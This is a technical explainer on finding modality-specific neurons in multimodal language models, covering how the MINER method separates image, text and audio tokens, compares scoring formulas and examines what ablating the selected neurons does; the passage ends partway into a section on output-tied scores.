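# Modality-specific neurons in multimodal language models: how to find them and what switching them off does

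## What a modality-specific neuron is

A modality-specific neuron is a small unit inside a multimodal large language model (MLLM) that scores high on some measure of importance for one modality, or kind of input. An MLLM takes images, video or audio as well as text. In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) described how to find these neurons and reported that switching off 2% of a model's neurons could cut its average benchmark score from 0.56 to 0.24. They wanted to make models easier to explain, because people in fields like medicine want to know how a model got from a scan to an answer. There may be practical uses too. *MNAFT*, for instance, is a fine-tuning method that uses the specialised roles of individual neurons to improve the translation of text in images.

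Whether a model needs these neurons is a separate question from whether they serve only one modality. The way a model processes pictures explains why.

### From a picture to an answer

Most MLLMs consist of an encoder for the non-text input, a connector (usually a projector) and a language model. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that MINER uses for images and video. For example, a user might give this model a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a parked car and ask what colour the car is.

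The encoder is a vision transformer with about 675 million parameters. It divides the photograph into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector, a small network, then merges each block of two by two neighbouring squares into one vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. This produces 64 image tokens, and a start marker and an end marker bring the total to 66.

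A tokenizer splits the question into short pieces of text, and the model looks up a vector for each piece. The model then arranges all the vectors in a single sequence, with the image tokens between their two markers, the question beside them, and other markers showing whose turn it is in the conversation. These markers are special tokens, which Huang and colleagues count as a separate modality because they belong to neither the picture nor the question.

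From here on, the same weights process image and text tokens, although the position numbers of image tokens differ slightly because they record height and width. Each layer has two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, only from earlier ones to later ones, and then the feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each of the roughly 152,000 entries in its vocabulary. It picks one, perhaps "red", appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next token.

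When the picture comes before the question, the one-way flow keeps information about the question out of the image tokens but lets the question's tokens take in a good deal of information about the picture. A "text token" in the middle of the network is therefore one that started out as text. Its vector may by then hold plenty of visual information, so a neuron that is active on text tokens could be responding to the picture.

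Models process sound in the same way. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an audio encoder that started from the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 and produces one vector for about every 40 milliseconds of sound, or 25 a second. Newer models keep this arrangement. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a different audio encoder that produces 12.5 tokens a second, half the earlier rate.

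### The neuron and its activation

The FFN expands each token's vector, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to the original width. In the plain form this is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, with $d$ numbers. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns it into $N$ numbers, $f$ acts on each of them separately (the common choice ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the $N$ numbers back into $d$. Each of the $N$ middle positions is a neuron. Its activation on this token is $h_n = f(x \cdot w_n)$, where $w_n$ is column $n$ of $W_{\text{in}}$. With $v_n$ for row $n$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, the whole network is a sum over neurons:

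$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n v_n$$

So a neuron compares the token with one fixed vector and adds another fixed vector in proportion to the match.

Qwen2 models do not use this plain form. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, chose SwiGLU, a gated version that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed and tested. It has three matrices instead of two:

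$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

SiLU multiplies a number by its sigmoid, so large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and negative ones shrink towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Shazeer found that the gated version predicted missing text better than ReLU at equal size, but did not explain why.

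Because of the gate, a neuron's "activation" could mean either the gate's output or the product of that output and the "up" value. The product is the input to the last matrix, so it determines how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. But *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which MINER builds on, uses the gate's output and counts a neuron as active when that output exceeds zero.

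The two can differ widely. Suppose the gate's input is 2, which SiLU turns into about 1.76. If the up value is −3, the product is about −5.3 and the neuron has a large effect. If the up value is 0.01, the product is about 0.02 and the neuron has almost no effect. By the gate rule, the neuron is equally active in both cases. Huang and colleagues give the plain formula, although the models they study have gated FFNs, so we can't tell from the formula which number their scores use. The choice matters for ranking neurons and for any experiment that sets them to a value other than zero. It doesn't matter for switching a neuron off, because a zero in either place makes the product zero.

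The number of neurons in a model is the number of layers multiplied by the width of the FFN. Yang and colleagues list 28 layers and a width of 18,944 for the 7B model of Qwen2, which makes 530,432 neurons, and 2% of those is about 10,600. Each neuron has a separate activation for every token, so a sequence of 100 tokens produces about 53 million activations.

Qwen2-Audio has fewer neurons because Chu and colleagues built it on the older Qwen-7B, not Qwen2. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) lists 32 layers for Qwen-7B, a hidden size of 4,096 and an FFN width of 8/3 times the hidden size. That gives roughly 350,000 neurons, so the same 2% is about 7,000.

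The definitions still hold for recent models. *Reviser* (2026) lists the same 28 layers and width of 18,944 for Qwen2.5-7B. *QuLoC* (2026) gives the SwiGLU formula for Qwen3.5, whose 27B model has about 1.1 million neurons, counted the same way.

### Why researchers look in the FFN

The usual justification goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They interpret the sum over neurons as a memory lookup. The vector $w_n$ is a key that matches some pattern in the input, and $v_n$ is the value the network retrieves when the pattern occurs.

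They tested this on a text-only model with 16 layers and 65,536 neurons. They randomly chose 160 neurons, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were often shallow, such as a shared last word, while patterns in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

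Geva and colleagues treated each value as a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the input that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never agreed in the lower layers. In the upper layers, agreement reached 3.5%, which is low but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. Individual neurons in that model had fairly interpretable triggers but seldom determined the output alone, which is a decent argument for selecting thousands of them.

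*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the approach some support by comparing it with networks trained specifically to extract readable features. But the 2020 experiment used text and ungated FFNs, so extending its findings to image tokens in a gated model is an extrapolation.

Encoders also contain FFN neurons. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) studies them in speech models, and Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, found specialised neurons in the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. Huang and colleagues leave the encoders out so that they can draw the neurons for all modalities from one shared pool. They also cite Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), who found that images and text come to align in meaning inside the language model, not in the projector. Leaving the encoders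 out seems justified even without these reasons, because specialisation is surprising only where the input is mixed, and every neuron in a vision encoder is specific to images because it receives nothing else.

### Responding, sharing and mattering

Researchers use quite different properties to decide whether a neuron is "modality-specific" or "multimodal", and these properties are easy to confuse.

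A neuron may respond to one modality. For example, its activation may be high on image tokens and low on text tokens, whatever the image shows. Recording activations is enough to check this, because the claim is about when the neuron is active.

A neuron may instead respond to one concept in several modalities, for example to a photograph of a dog and to the word "dog". Such a concept neuron is close to the opposite of a modality-specific one, though both appear in papers on "multimodal neurons". Huang and colleagues place most earlier multimodal work in this category, including Goh and colleagues (2021), Schwettmann and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023). According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), Schwettmann and colleagues connected an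 image encoder to a frozen, text-only language model through one linear layer, and found neurons in the deeper layers that turned visual content into matching words. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that earlier methods could only tie a neuron to a single token, and they model how several neurons contribute to a concept together.

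To find out whether the model's output depends on a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation, not just record it. A very active neuron may add a vector that later layers don't use, or one that other neurons supply anyway. Ablation, or deactivation, means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value, usually zero, while the model runs. If the model then does worse at a task, its performance on that task depended on the neuron.

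These properties can occur together. The neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues found responded to concepts and also had a causal effect on the captions. But none of the properties implies another, and MINER mixes them. The term "modality-specific" suggests neurons that are active for only one modality, while the stated aim, to find neurons "critical for processing multimodal samples", concerns dependence. The method ranks neurons by how strongly they activate on a given modality's tokens, whether or not they also activate on the others, so "modality-specific" here is best read as "high-scoring for some modality". The same neuron can be selected for both images and text, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such overlaps can leave them with fewer neurons than they set out to select.

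### From languages to modalities

The approach came from research on languages. Tang and colleagues fed Wikipedia text to models such as LLaMA-2, 100 million tokens per language, and recorded how often each neuron was active. They used an entropy score to pick the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or two languages. Setting the neurons for one language to zero mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language. In one test, they switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese in LLaMA-2 70B and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe the summit of Everest. It replied in a mix of Traditional characters and English. However, about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlapped, and switching off those for either language made the model worse at the other.

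Huo and colleagues applied the same score to MLLMs, comparing five visual domains (everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing) instead of languages. The effects were milder, and accuracy changed by at most 10%. Four of the researchers also worked on MINER, which followed a few months later.

In both studies a whole sample could carry one label, because a Wikipedia article has one language and an X-ray belongs to one domain. A photograph with a question attached has no single modality, so MINER has to work at the level of tokens. Huang and colleagues say they are the first to analyse modality-specific neurons in MLLMs. That needs a qualification, since Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, published a method the same year that traces a model's outputs back to neurons and also claims to reveal modality-specific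 knowledge. MINER's own procedure has four stages:

1. **Modality separation** sorts the input tokens into one token set for each modality.
2. **Importance score calculation** reduces a neuron's activations over a token set to a single number.
3. **Importance score aggregation** combines these numbers across samples and datasets into the importance score matrix, a table with an entry for every modality, layer and neuron.
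4. **Modality-specific neuron selection** takes the highest entries in that table and turns them into a mask, the list of neurons to switch off.

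## Separating text, image and audio inside one language model

Every token has a clear modality at the input, but attention soon carries information about the image into the text tokens. To score how strongly a neuron responds to images, researchers therefore have to choose which activations to count. They choose by the token's position, by the wording of the query, or by running each modality through the model separately, and the meaning of "modality-specific" differs slightly between these methods.

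Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, showed that image and text information mix so thoroughly that the tokens of a generic instruction come to hold a rough description of the photograph it accompanies. They gave InternVL2-76B, a large open model, photographs with the instruction "describe the image". In one experiment they blocked attention from the answer's tokens to the image tokens, so any information about the picture had to arrive through the instruction. The model still named many of the right objects. Kaduri and colleagues had another language model compare the objects in each altered description with those in the original. Over 80 photographs the average F1 score was 0.4, where 1 means that the two lists match and 0 that they have nothing in common. Even runs that the blocking barely affected scored only about 0.8, because it is often ambiguous what counts as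 the same object, so 0.4 is about half of what was achievable.

Sound can take a similar route, depending on the task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, studied four recent audio-language models, including Qwen3-Omni. Blocking the direct route from the audio tokens to the answer's tokens generally harmed speech transcription most, while blocking the route through the prompt generally did more harm when the models answered questions about a recording. The researchers also joined pairs of clips end to end and trained linear classifiers on the average vector at the prompt's positions. At the best layer, these classifiers recognised the spoken commands, musical genres or types of sound with 67% to 90% accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, so the prompt's positions can hold information about the audio.

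### Sorting tokens by position

Huang and colleagues label each token by its origin and keep that label through every layer. Each modality $m$ in a sample has a token set $T_m$, and the sets divide the input without overlapping:

$$T_{\text{input}} = \bigcup_{m} T_m, \qquad T_m \cap T_{m'} = \emptyset \ \text{ for } m \neq m'$$

In the example of the parked car, the image set contains 64 tokens and the text set contains the question's few tokens. The special set contains the two image markers and the markers that show whose turn it is. A neuron's image score uses only its activations at the 64 image positions.

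They tried three partitions:

- **All separate**, their default, has sets for text, special tokens, image, video and audio.
- **Text and special tokens merged** keeps the other sets as they are.
- **Everything as one modality** has a single set, which amounts to labelling whole samples, as the earlier studies of languages and domains did.

To compare the partitions, the researchers selected neurons under each one, switched those neurons off and measured how far performance fell. The fully separate partition caused the largest fall, and the single set caused a relatively small one. This favors separate sets for finding neurons that matter to performance, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate. The separate partition could do more damage simply by picking out neurons that handle turn markers, which every prompt contains.

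Special tokens are hard to classify under this scheme because they may hold information about the picture or the question. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, found an extreme case in Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch on images and text together. In these models, most of the visual information that reaches the text passes through the token that marks the end of the image. Blocking attention to that token harmed captions more than blocking attention to all the image tokens did. Grouping special tokens with text in these models would therefore count the main carrier of visual information as text.

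LLaVA-OneVision, which uses Qwen2-7B as its language model, instead keeps the information spread over the image tokens, and its end marker holds little of it. I expect Qwen2-VL to behave similarly, since both attach an image encoder to a Qwen2 language model, but Serra and colleagues did not test that model.

To carry the input labels through the whole network, Huang and colleagues assume that most of the content of a token set stays inside it, and that only a small part, related to the question, moves elsewhere. Their example is a photograph in which the licence plate alone is enough to answer the question. They then treat attention as if it worked only within each set. As far as their formulas show, this affects only how they interpret the activations. The model's attention runs as usual, and they compute the scores from the resulting activations.

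### Testing the independence assumption

Huang and colleagues checked the assumption on MSVD-QA, a dataset of questions about short videos. Total attention was much higher between tokens in the same set than between tokens in different sets, but this is weaker evidence for the assumption than it appears to be.

One problem is that the one-way flow of attention favours this result whatever the model does. Each token distributes a total attention weight of 1. Suppose a 20-token question follows a 1,000-token video, ignoring special tokens. The video tokens can't attend to the question, so all 1,000 units of their attention stay within the video set. Even if the question's tokens attended only to the video, cross-set attention would be 20 units out of 1,020, or about 2%, and within-set attention would be 50 times as large. Huang and colleagues describe their figures as cumulative attention,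 which suggests a plain sum of this kind.

Attention weight is also an indirect measure of how much information moves. What token $i$ receives from the other tokens in a layer is

$$\sum_j A_{i,j}\, v_j$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. A large weight on a vector with nothing useful in it moves nothing useful.

In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token receives between 66% and 86% of text tokens' attention to the image. To test what that token contains, Serra and colleagues took its vector for each of 10,000 animal photographs, found the 30 most similar vectors and counted how many came from photographs of the same kind of animal. The share was close to zero for the last image token and over 40% for the end-of-image marker.

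Tokens at the start of the prompt can also distort the totals. *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) reports that the first five tokens receive far more attention than the others in every layer. If those are special tokens, they add to the cross-set total without necessarily transferring any image information to the text, so the bias can go in either direction.

Huang and colleagues ran the check after switching off the neurons they had selected on MSVD-QA. In a separate experiment on image captions, they found that switching off a modality's neurons reduced the attention-based flow from that modality's tokens to the last token. The model they checked may therefore have had less cross-set flow than usual.

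A small flow of information can carry the answer, and this more basic problem would remain even if attention were counted perfectly. To say what colour the car is, the model needs only one fact from the 64 image tokens. Kaduri and colleagues built a compressed context twenty times smaller than the full one and kept 96% of the performance on questions about images. Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that key information passes between the sets and is hard to capture.

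Other methods come closer to measuring how the flow affects the model's output. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, so a connection counts for more if a small change in it would affect the model's loss. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) goes further by using attention knockout, the kind of blocking Kaduri and colleagues also used. Knockout sets the attention scores between two chosen groups of tokens to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. The paper then measures how the probability of the answer changes.

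*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment to find which text tokens receive image information. The experiment blocks text tokens in turn and records how much the model's score for the answer falls. The results show that image information reaches text positions other than the final one, so blocking only the final token does not stop the flow completely.

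Knockout disturbs more than the route being tested because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, removing some connections makes the remaining attention weights larger. A small effect also doesn't prove that a route carries no information. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the instruction's tokens from attending to the image but let the answer's tokens do so, the F1 score fell to zero. The instruction's tokens clearly matter, but some of that drop could come from putting the model in a state that never occurred in training.

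On this evidence, the independence assumption describes text positions poorly. It is more accurate for image positions if the image comes first, so a high score on image tokens is easier to interpret than a high score on text tokens.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also sorts neurons by the token positions where they are active. It distinguishes visual neurons, text neurons and "multi-modal neurons", which are highly active on both kinds of token. One multi-modal neuron was active on the part of a picture showing doughnuts and on text about them. It may recognise the concept in both forms, but if the picture came before the text, it may also be detecting visual information that attention had already copied to the text tokens.

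### Stand-ins for image-only and audio-only data

The research on languages could use text in a single language, but pictures and sounds have no exact equivalent because the model also needs an instruction telling it what to do with them. Huang and colleagues therefore attach the same prompt to every item in a dataset, so that only the picture or recording changes. To approximate image-only data, they use photographs from COCO, a captioning benchmark. For audio, they use LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, and VocalSound, a collection of noises such as coughs and laughter.

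A text prompt isn't neutral just because it is the same for every input. The COCO prompt includes four sample captions, all about a man on a motorcycle or moped, which make up 53 of its 75 words. These captions accompany every photograph, whatever it shows. The VocalSound prompt lists the six possible answers, so the word "cough" is present even when the recording is of a sneeze. The LibriSpeech prompt is less of a problem because it only asks for a plain transcription.

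The main drawback is that the text prompt is the same in every sample. If the prompt comes before the picture, its tokens have the same vectors each time, so a thousand samples contain no more information about how the model handles text than one does. If the picture comes first, the vectors at the text positions vary only because the pictures do, even though those tokens are labelled "text". Comparing activations at those positions would test the independence assumption fairly directly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the repetitive prompt lowers the quality of the neurons they select.

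### Why token counts matter

The datasets have similar numbers of samples, but the number of tokens varies widely by modality. Qwen2-Audio turns a ten-second recording into about 250 tokens, and Emu3 turns an image into 1,024. In the experiments with InternVL2-76B, the query text made up less than 5% of all tokens.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 on each of 1,024 image tokens and 2 on each of 20 text tokens. Its activations add up to 102.4 for the image and 40 for the text, so it looks like an image neuron, although it is twenty times as active on each text token. Averaging within each set removes the effect of the different token counts, which is why Huang and colleagues compute scores within each token set.

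Averaging removes the effect of set size from a sum, but some of their scores use the maximum activation, which still tends to be higher for the larger set even when the neuron responds identically to both kinds of token. For example, if a neuron has a 1% chance of a very high activation on any token, independently of the others, it has an 18% chance of at least one among 20 text tokens and is almost certain to have one among 1,024 image tokens.

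### Asking for the same fact in different ways

Another way to separate modalities is to label the whole query and leave the tokens alone. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, took this route because they wanted to correct outdated facts in a model, and found that a correction made with pictures often failed when they asked about the same fact in text. They took facts from an existing benchmark, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each one as three queries, and had people check the results:

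- The text-only query names the subject and has no picture.
- The image query has a picture and refers to the subject with a phrase such as "the person in the photo", without a name.
- The combined query has both the picture and the name.

Fu and colleagues looked for the neurons that help a model produce a fact when it has to identify the fact's subject from a name, a picture or both. They score neurons only at the final token, where the model produces its answer, by how strongly each neuron pushes the output towards the target word. By that point attention has already combined information from the inputs, so the method does not need to assume that the sets of neurons for each kind of query are independent. They found little overlap between the neurons for text-only queries and those for image queries.

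However, the "image query" still contains a question in words, and it differs from the text-only query in more than modality. If the question is which club a footballer plays for, a model given a photograph has to recognise the player before it can recall the club. It also has to process the phrase "the person in the photo" and many extra tokens. A neuron identified only for the image query could be involved in any of this.

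The combined query, which includes both the name and the picture, helps a little to separate the effect of modality from that of wording. If the rest of the wording stays the same, comparing it with the image query shows the effect of adding the name, and comparing it with the text-only query shows the effect of adding the picture. A baseline from paraphrases would help more, because if two text-only wordings of the same question already select quite different neurons, a difference between text and image queries is weaker evidence of an effect of modality.

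### Running each modality separately

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, separate the modalities further by running the model twice. In the first run, it receives a recording of an angry voice followed by a question about the speaker's emotional tone. In the second, it receives only a sentence such as "The speaker feels angry." They average each neuron's activation over the audio positions in the first run and over the description in the second. The first run also contains text, but the question comes after the recording, so it can't affect the activations at the audio positions.

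They then subtract what is common to all labels. For a label $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ (the five emotions, say), a neuron's distinctiveness in modality $m$ is

$$s^m(c) = \mu^m(c) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} \mu^m(c')$$

where $\mu^m(c)$ is its average activation for that label. Suppose one neuron averages 5.0 on angry voices and 4.9 on the other emotions, while another averages 1.2 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.1 and 1.0, so the quieter neuron ranks much higher. The subtraction is sensible if the aim is to find a concept, but it also removes any neuron that responds to all audio equally, which is exactly what one would want to keep in a search for audio-specific neurons. This procedure therefore answers a different question from MINER's, namely whether sound and text that mean the same thing activate the same neurons.

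The text run might find neurons for a word rather than for the idea it names. Lin and colleagues used templates to write five descriptions for each label, and within a task only the label word changes from one label to the next. When they replaced that word with a synonym, such as "furious" for "angry", they selected largely the same neurons, which eases this concern. They also found less overlap for mismatched pairs, such as the sound of a dog and a description of a cat, than for matching pairs.

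One of their three models, DeSTA2.5-Audio, can also get information about a recording from text, because it receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech. Lin and colleagues leave the transcript's tokens out of the audio average, but the model can still use them to answer. For example, it can tell from a French transcript that the speech is in French, even if the neurons that respond to sound are switched off.

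| Procedure | What it isolates | Main confound | How the confound shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| By token position (Huang and colleagues) | Activations at positions that began as text, special, image, video or audio tokens | Attention copies image and audio information into text positions | With a fixed prompt after the image, activations on the prompt change when only the image changes |
| By query (Fu and colleagues) | Neurons that help to produce one fact when a name, a picture or both identify its subject | Wording and the need to recognise the subject change along with the modality | Paraphrases of the text-only query select different neurons even though the modality is the same |
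| By separate runs (Lin and colleagues) | Neurons distinctive of one concept in sound and in text | The text run may pick out the label word instead of the concept | Synonyms for the label select different neurons |

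## Scoring a neuron's importance to a modality

After sorting the tokens by modality, researchers have a separate list of each neuron's activations for every modality. For a photograph and a short question, that might be 64 numbers for the image and 20 for the text. To rank half a million neurons, researchers must reduce each list to one importance score. Changing the scoring formula can move the same neuron from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

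### The five scores in MINER

Huang and colleagues define five scores. Take one neuron and one token set $T_m$ with $I_m$ tokens, and let $h_j$ be the neuron's activation on token $j$ of that set. Prob is the share of tokens with an activation above zero, Mean is the average activation and Max is the highest one:

$$\text{Prob} = \frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{j=1}^{I_m}\mathbb{1}[h_j>0], \qquad \text{Mean} = \frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{j=1}^{I_m}h_j, \qquad \text{Max} = \max_j h_j$$

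The symbol $\mathbb{1}[h_j>0]$ equals 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it isn't.

Attn-Q and Attn-K are averages in which attention determines how much each token counts:

$$\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{I_m} w_j(t_i)\,h_j$$

Here $I$ is the number of tokens in the whole input. For each input token $t_i$, the weights $w_j(t_i)$ add up to 1 over the set. They depend on the attention from $t_i$ to token $j$ in Attn-Q, and on the attention from token $j$ to $t_i$ in Attn-K.

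Suppose an image has only four tokens, and compare three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activations on the image tokens | Prob | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 6.0 | 0.25 | 1.425 | 6.0 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A scores higher than B on frequency but lower on the mean and the maximum. Huang and colleagues use this kind of case to argue against frequency, the only measure used in the earlier studies of languages and visual domains. A neuron that is often slightly active may contribute less than one that is rarely but strongly active. B could respond to the one part of the picture showing a licence plate, and its activation on that token is 30 times A's maximum.

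C is a more serious problem. Suppose its activation is 5 on every token of every modality. It then has the highest mean of the three neurons for images, and it would also have a higher mean than neurons like A and B for text and audio, yet it is specific to none of these modalities. Later layers may well rely on such a neuron, in which case switching it off would harm the model's handling of images and everything else. Each MINER score uses activations from only one token set, so the formulas don't penalize C for being equally active on the others.

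The mean also depends on whether the activation is the gate's output or its product with the "up" value. The gate's output never falls below about −0.28, but the product can be large in either direction. If a neuron's product is +5 on half the tokens and −5 on the other half, its mean is zero even though the neuron changes the residual stream on every token. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, state that they record the gate's output. They also point out that this output always has the same sign as the gate's input, so a frequency count needs only the sign.

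MINER's final score is a weighted sum of the five scores, which are on different scales. Prob can never exceed 1, while Max has no upper limit. If Prob, Mean and Max each have a weight of one third, B scores 2.56, of which Max contributes 2. The definition does not put the scores on a common scale, so frequency has little influence on the ranking of strongly active neurons.

### Why the attention-weighted scores are close to the mean

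Attention has much less influence on Attn-Q and Attn-K than their names suggest. Models calculate attention weights with softmax, a function that raises $e$ to the power of each number in a list and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Huang and colleagues define $\mathbf{A}$ as the attention matrix after softmax. But their formula for the weights then applies softmax to it again. For Attn-Q this gives

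$$w_j(t_i) = \frac{e^{A_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k} e^{A_{i,k}}}$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens in the set. Every entry of $\mathbf{A}$ is between 0 and 1, so $e^{A_{i,j}}$ is between 1 and 2.72. However unequal the attention was, no token can count for more than 2.72 times as much as another.

Imagine a set of 100 tokens and an input token that pays an attention of 0.5 to one of them and about 0.005 to each of the others. The second softmax gives the favoured token a weight of

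$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 99\,e^{0.005}} \approx \frac{1.65}{101.1} \approx 0.016$$

If a neuron's activation is 6 on one token and zero on the rest, and a plain mean gives that token a weight of 0.010, the plain mean is 0.06. The attention-weighted score is about 0.10. With the original attention weights, the score would have been 3.

The second softmax gives weight even to tokens that $t_i$ cannot attend to, because attention to later tokens is zero and $e^0 = 1$. A special token before the image has zero attention to all 64 image tokens, so the softmax weights them equally and the result is a plain mean. The score then averages this result with those for all the other input tokens.

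This analysis uses the published formulas, and the experiments' code may calculate the weights differently. Huang and colleagues may have meant to apply softmax only once, to the raw attention scores of the tokens in the set, which would have preserved the contrast between tokens. However, their results are consistent with applying it twice. When they selected neurons with one score at a time, the attention-weighted scores led to performance within 0.01 of the plain mean under every selection rule. This is modest support, since Prob's performance was also close. If the printed formulas are correct, MINER has about three distinct scores instead of five, and combining the five equally gives most of the weight to scores that are nearly the same as the mean.

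### Scores that compare conditions

To exclude neurons like C, a score has to compare a neuron's activity in one condition with its activity in others. Researchers have developed several such scores for languages, cultures and emotions. These scores could be applied to modalities by treating each token set as a condition, although text positions may already contain information about the image.

The most common scores are based on how often a neuron is active. Let $P_c$ be the share of tokens in condition $c$ on which the neuron is active, and let $\bar{P}$ be the average of these shares over all conditions.

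LAPE (language activation probability entropy) is the entropy score with which Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons. It rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1 and measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{c}\tilde{P}_c\log\tilde{P}_c, \qquad \tilde{P}_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'}P_{c'}}$$

A low value means that most of the activity is in one or two conditions.

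MAD (mean activation difference) is the distance between a neuron's frequency in one condition and its average frequency:

$$\text{MAD}(c) = \left|P_c - \bar{P}\right|$$

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues introduced ConAct (contrastive activation margin), which is the gap between the condition with the highest frequency and the runner-up:

$$\text{ConAct}(c) = P_c - \max_{c' \neq c}P_{c'} \quad \text{if } c \text{ is the top condition}$$

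A neuron counts only towards the condition for which it scores highest. For every other condition, it goes to the bottom of the ranking or gets a score of zero.

Here are these scores for C and three other invented neurons, with image, video and text as the conditions. A lower LAPE means a more specialised neuron.

| Neuron | Image | Video | Text | LAPE | MAD for image | ConAct for image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
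| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0 |

All three formulas put C at the bottom and D at the top, although F ties with D on MAD.

LAPE gives almost the same value to E, which is active on pictures and videos, and F, which is active on almost everything except pictures. It doesn't assign neurons to conditions, so researchers have to go back to the frequencies for that. It also ignores the overall level of activity, so a neuron that is active on 0.6% of image tokens and 0.05% of the others has the same entropy as D. Tang and colleagues therefore required a neuron's frequency in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the frequencies they recorded. In LLaMA-2 70B this threshold was 0.515, which D would pass but the rarely active neuron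 would not.

MAD treats D and F as equally specific to images, because taking the absolute value hides whether a neuron is unusually active or unusually quiet. This may be acceptable with many conditions, but if the only two are text and image, MAD can't be used to separate text neurons from image neurons. The average lies exactly halfway between the two conditions, so every neuron has the same MAD for both, and the top 1% for text and the top 1% for images are the same neurons. Anyone who uses this score on a model that reads only text and images has to keep the sign of the difference.

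ConAct scores D far higher than E, whereas MAD gives E about half of D's score. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues preferred a margin because they suspected that a large distance from the average often reflects a neuron's general variability, not a link to one culture. When they compared questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups, about a tenth of the neurons in two of their three models (12.27% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9.57% in Pangea-7B) had frequencies that varied across cultures by more than their mean.

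But a margin depends on which conditions are compared. Qwen2-VL processes images and videos with the same encoder, so it probably has many neurons like E. ConAct would discard these neurons if images and videos were separate conditions, but could rank them near the top if researchers merged the two into one visual condition. Researchers have to decide what counts as a modality, because no scoring formula can determine that.

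Like Prob, these three scores ignore the size of the activation. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every image token and 0.1 on every text token, its frequency is 1 in both conditions and it looks just like C. Tang and colleagues tested a variant of LAPE that uses mean activations (LAVE), but it separated languages less cleanly. In LLaMA-2 7B, for example, switching off the neurons it selected for Indonesian also made the model worse at predicting Spanish. Neurons chosen by plain frequency showed no clear language pattern. At least for languages, comparing conditions helped more than measuring the size of activations. The distinctiveness score of Lin and colleagues combines the two ideas by subtracting a neuron's average activation under the other labels.

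### Scores tied to the output

The scores above describe only when a neuron is active. They leave out $v_n$, the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, so a neuron can score high without affecting the answer.

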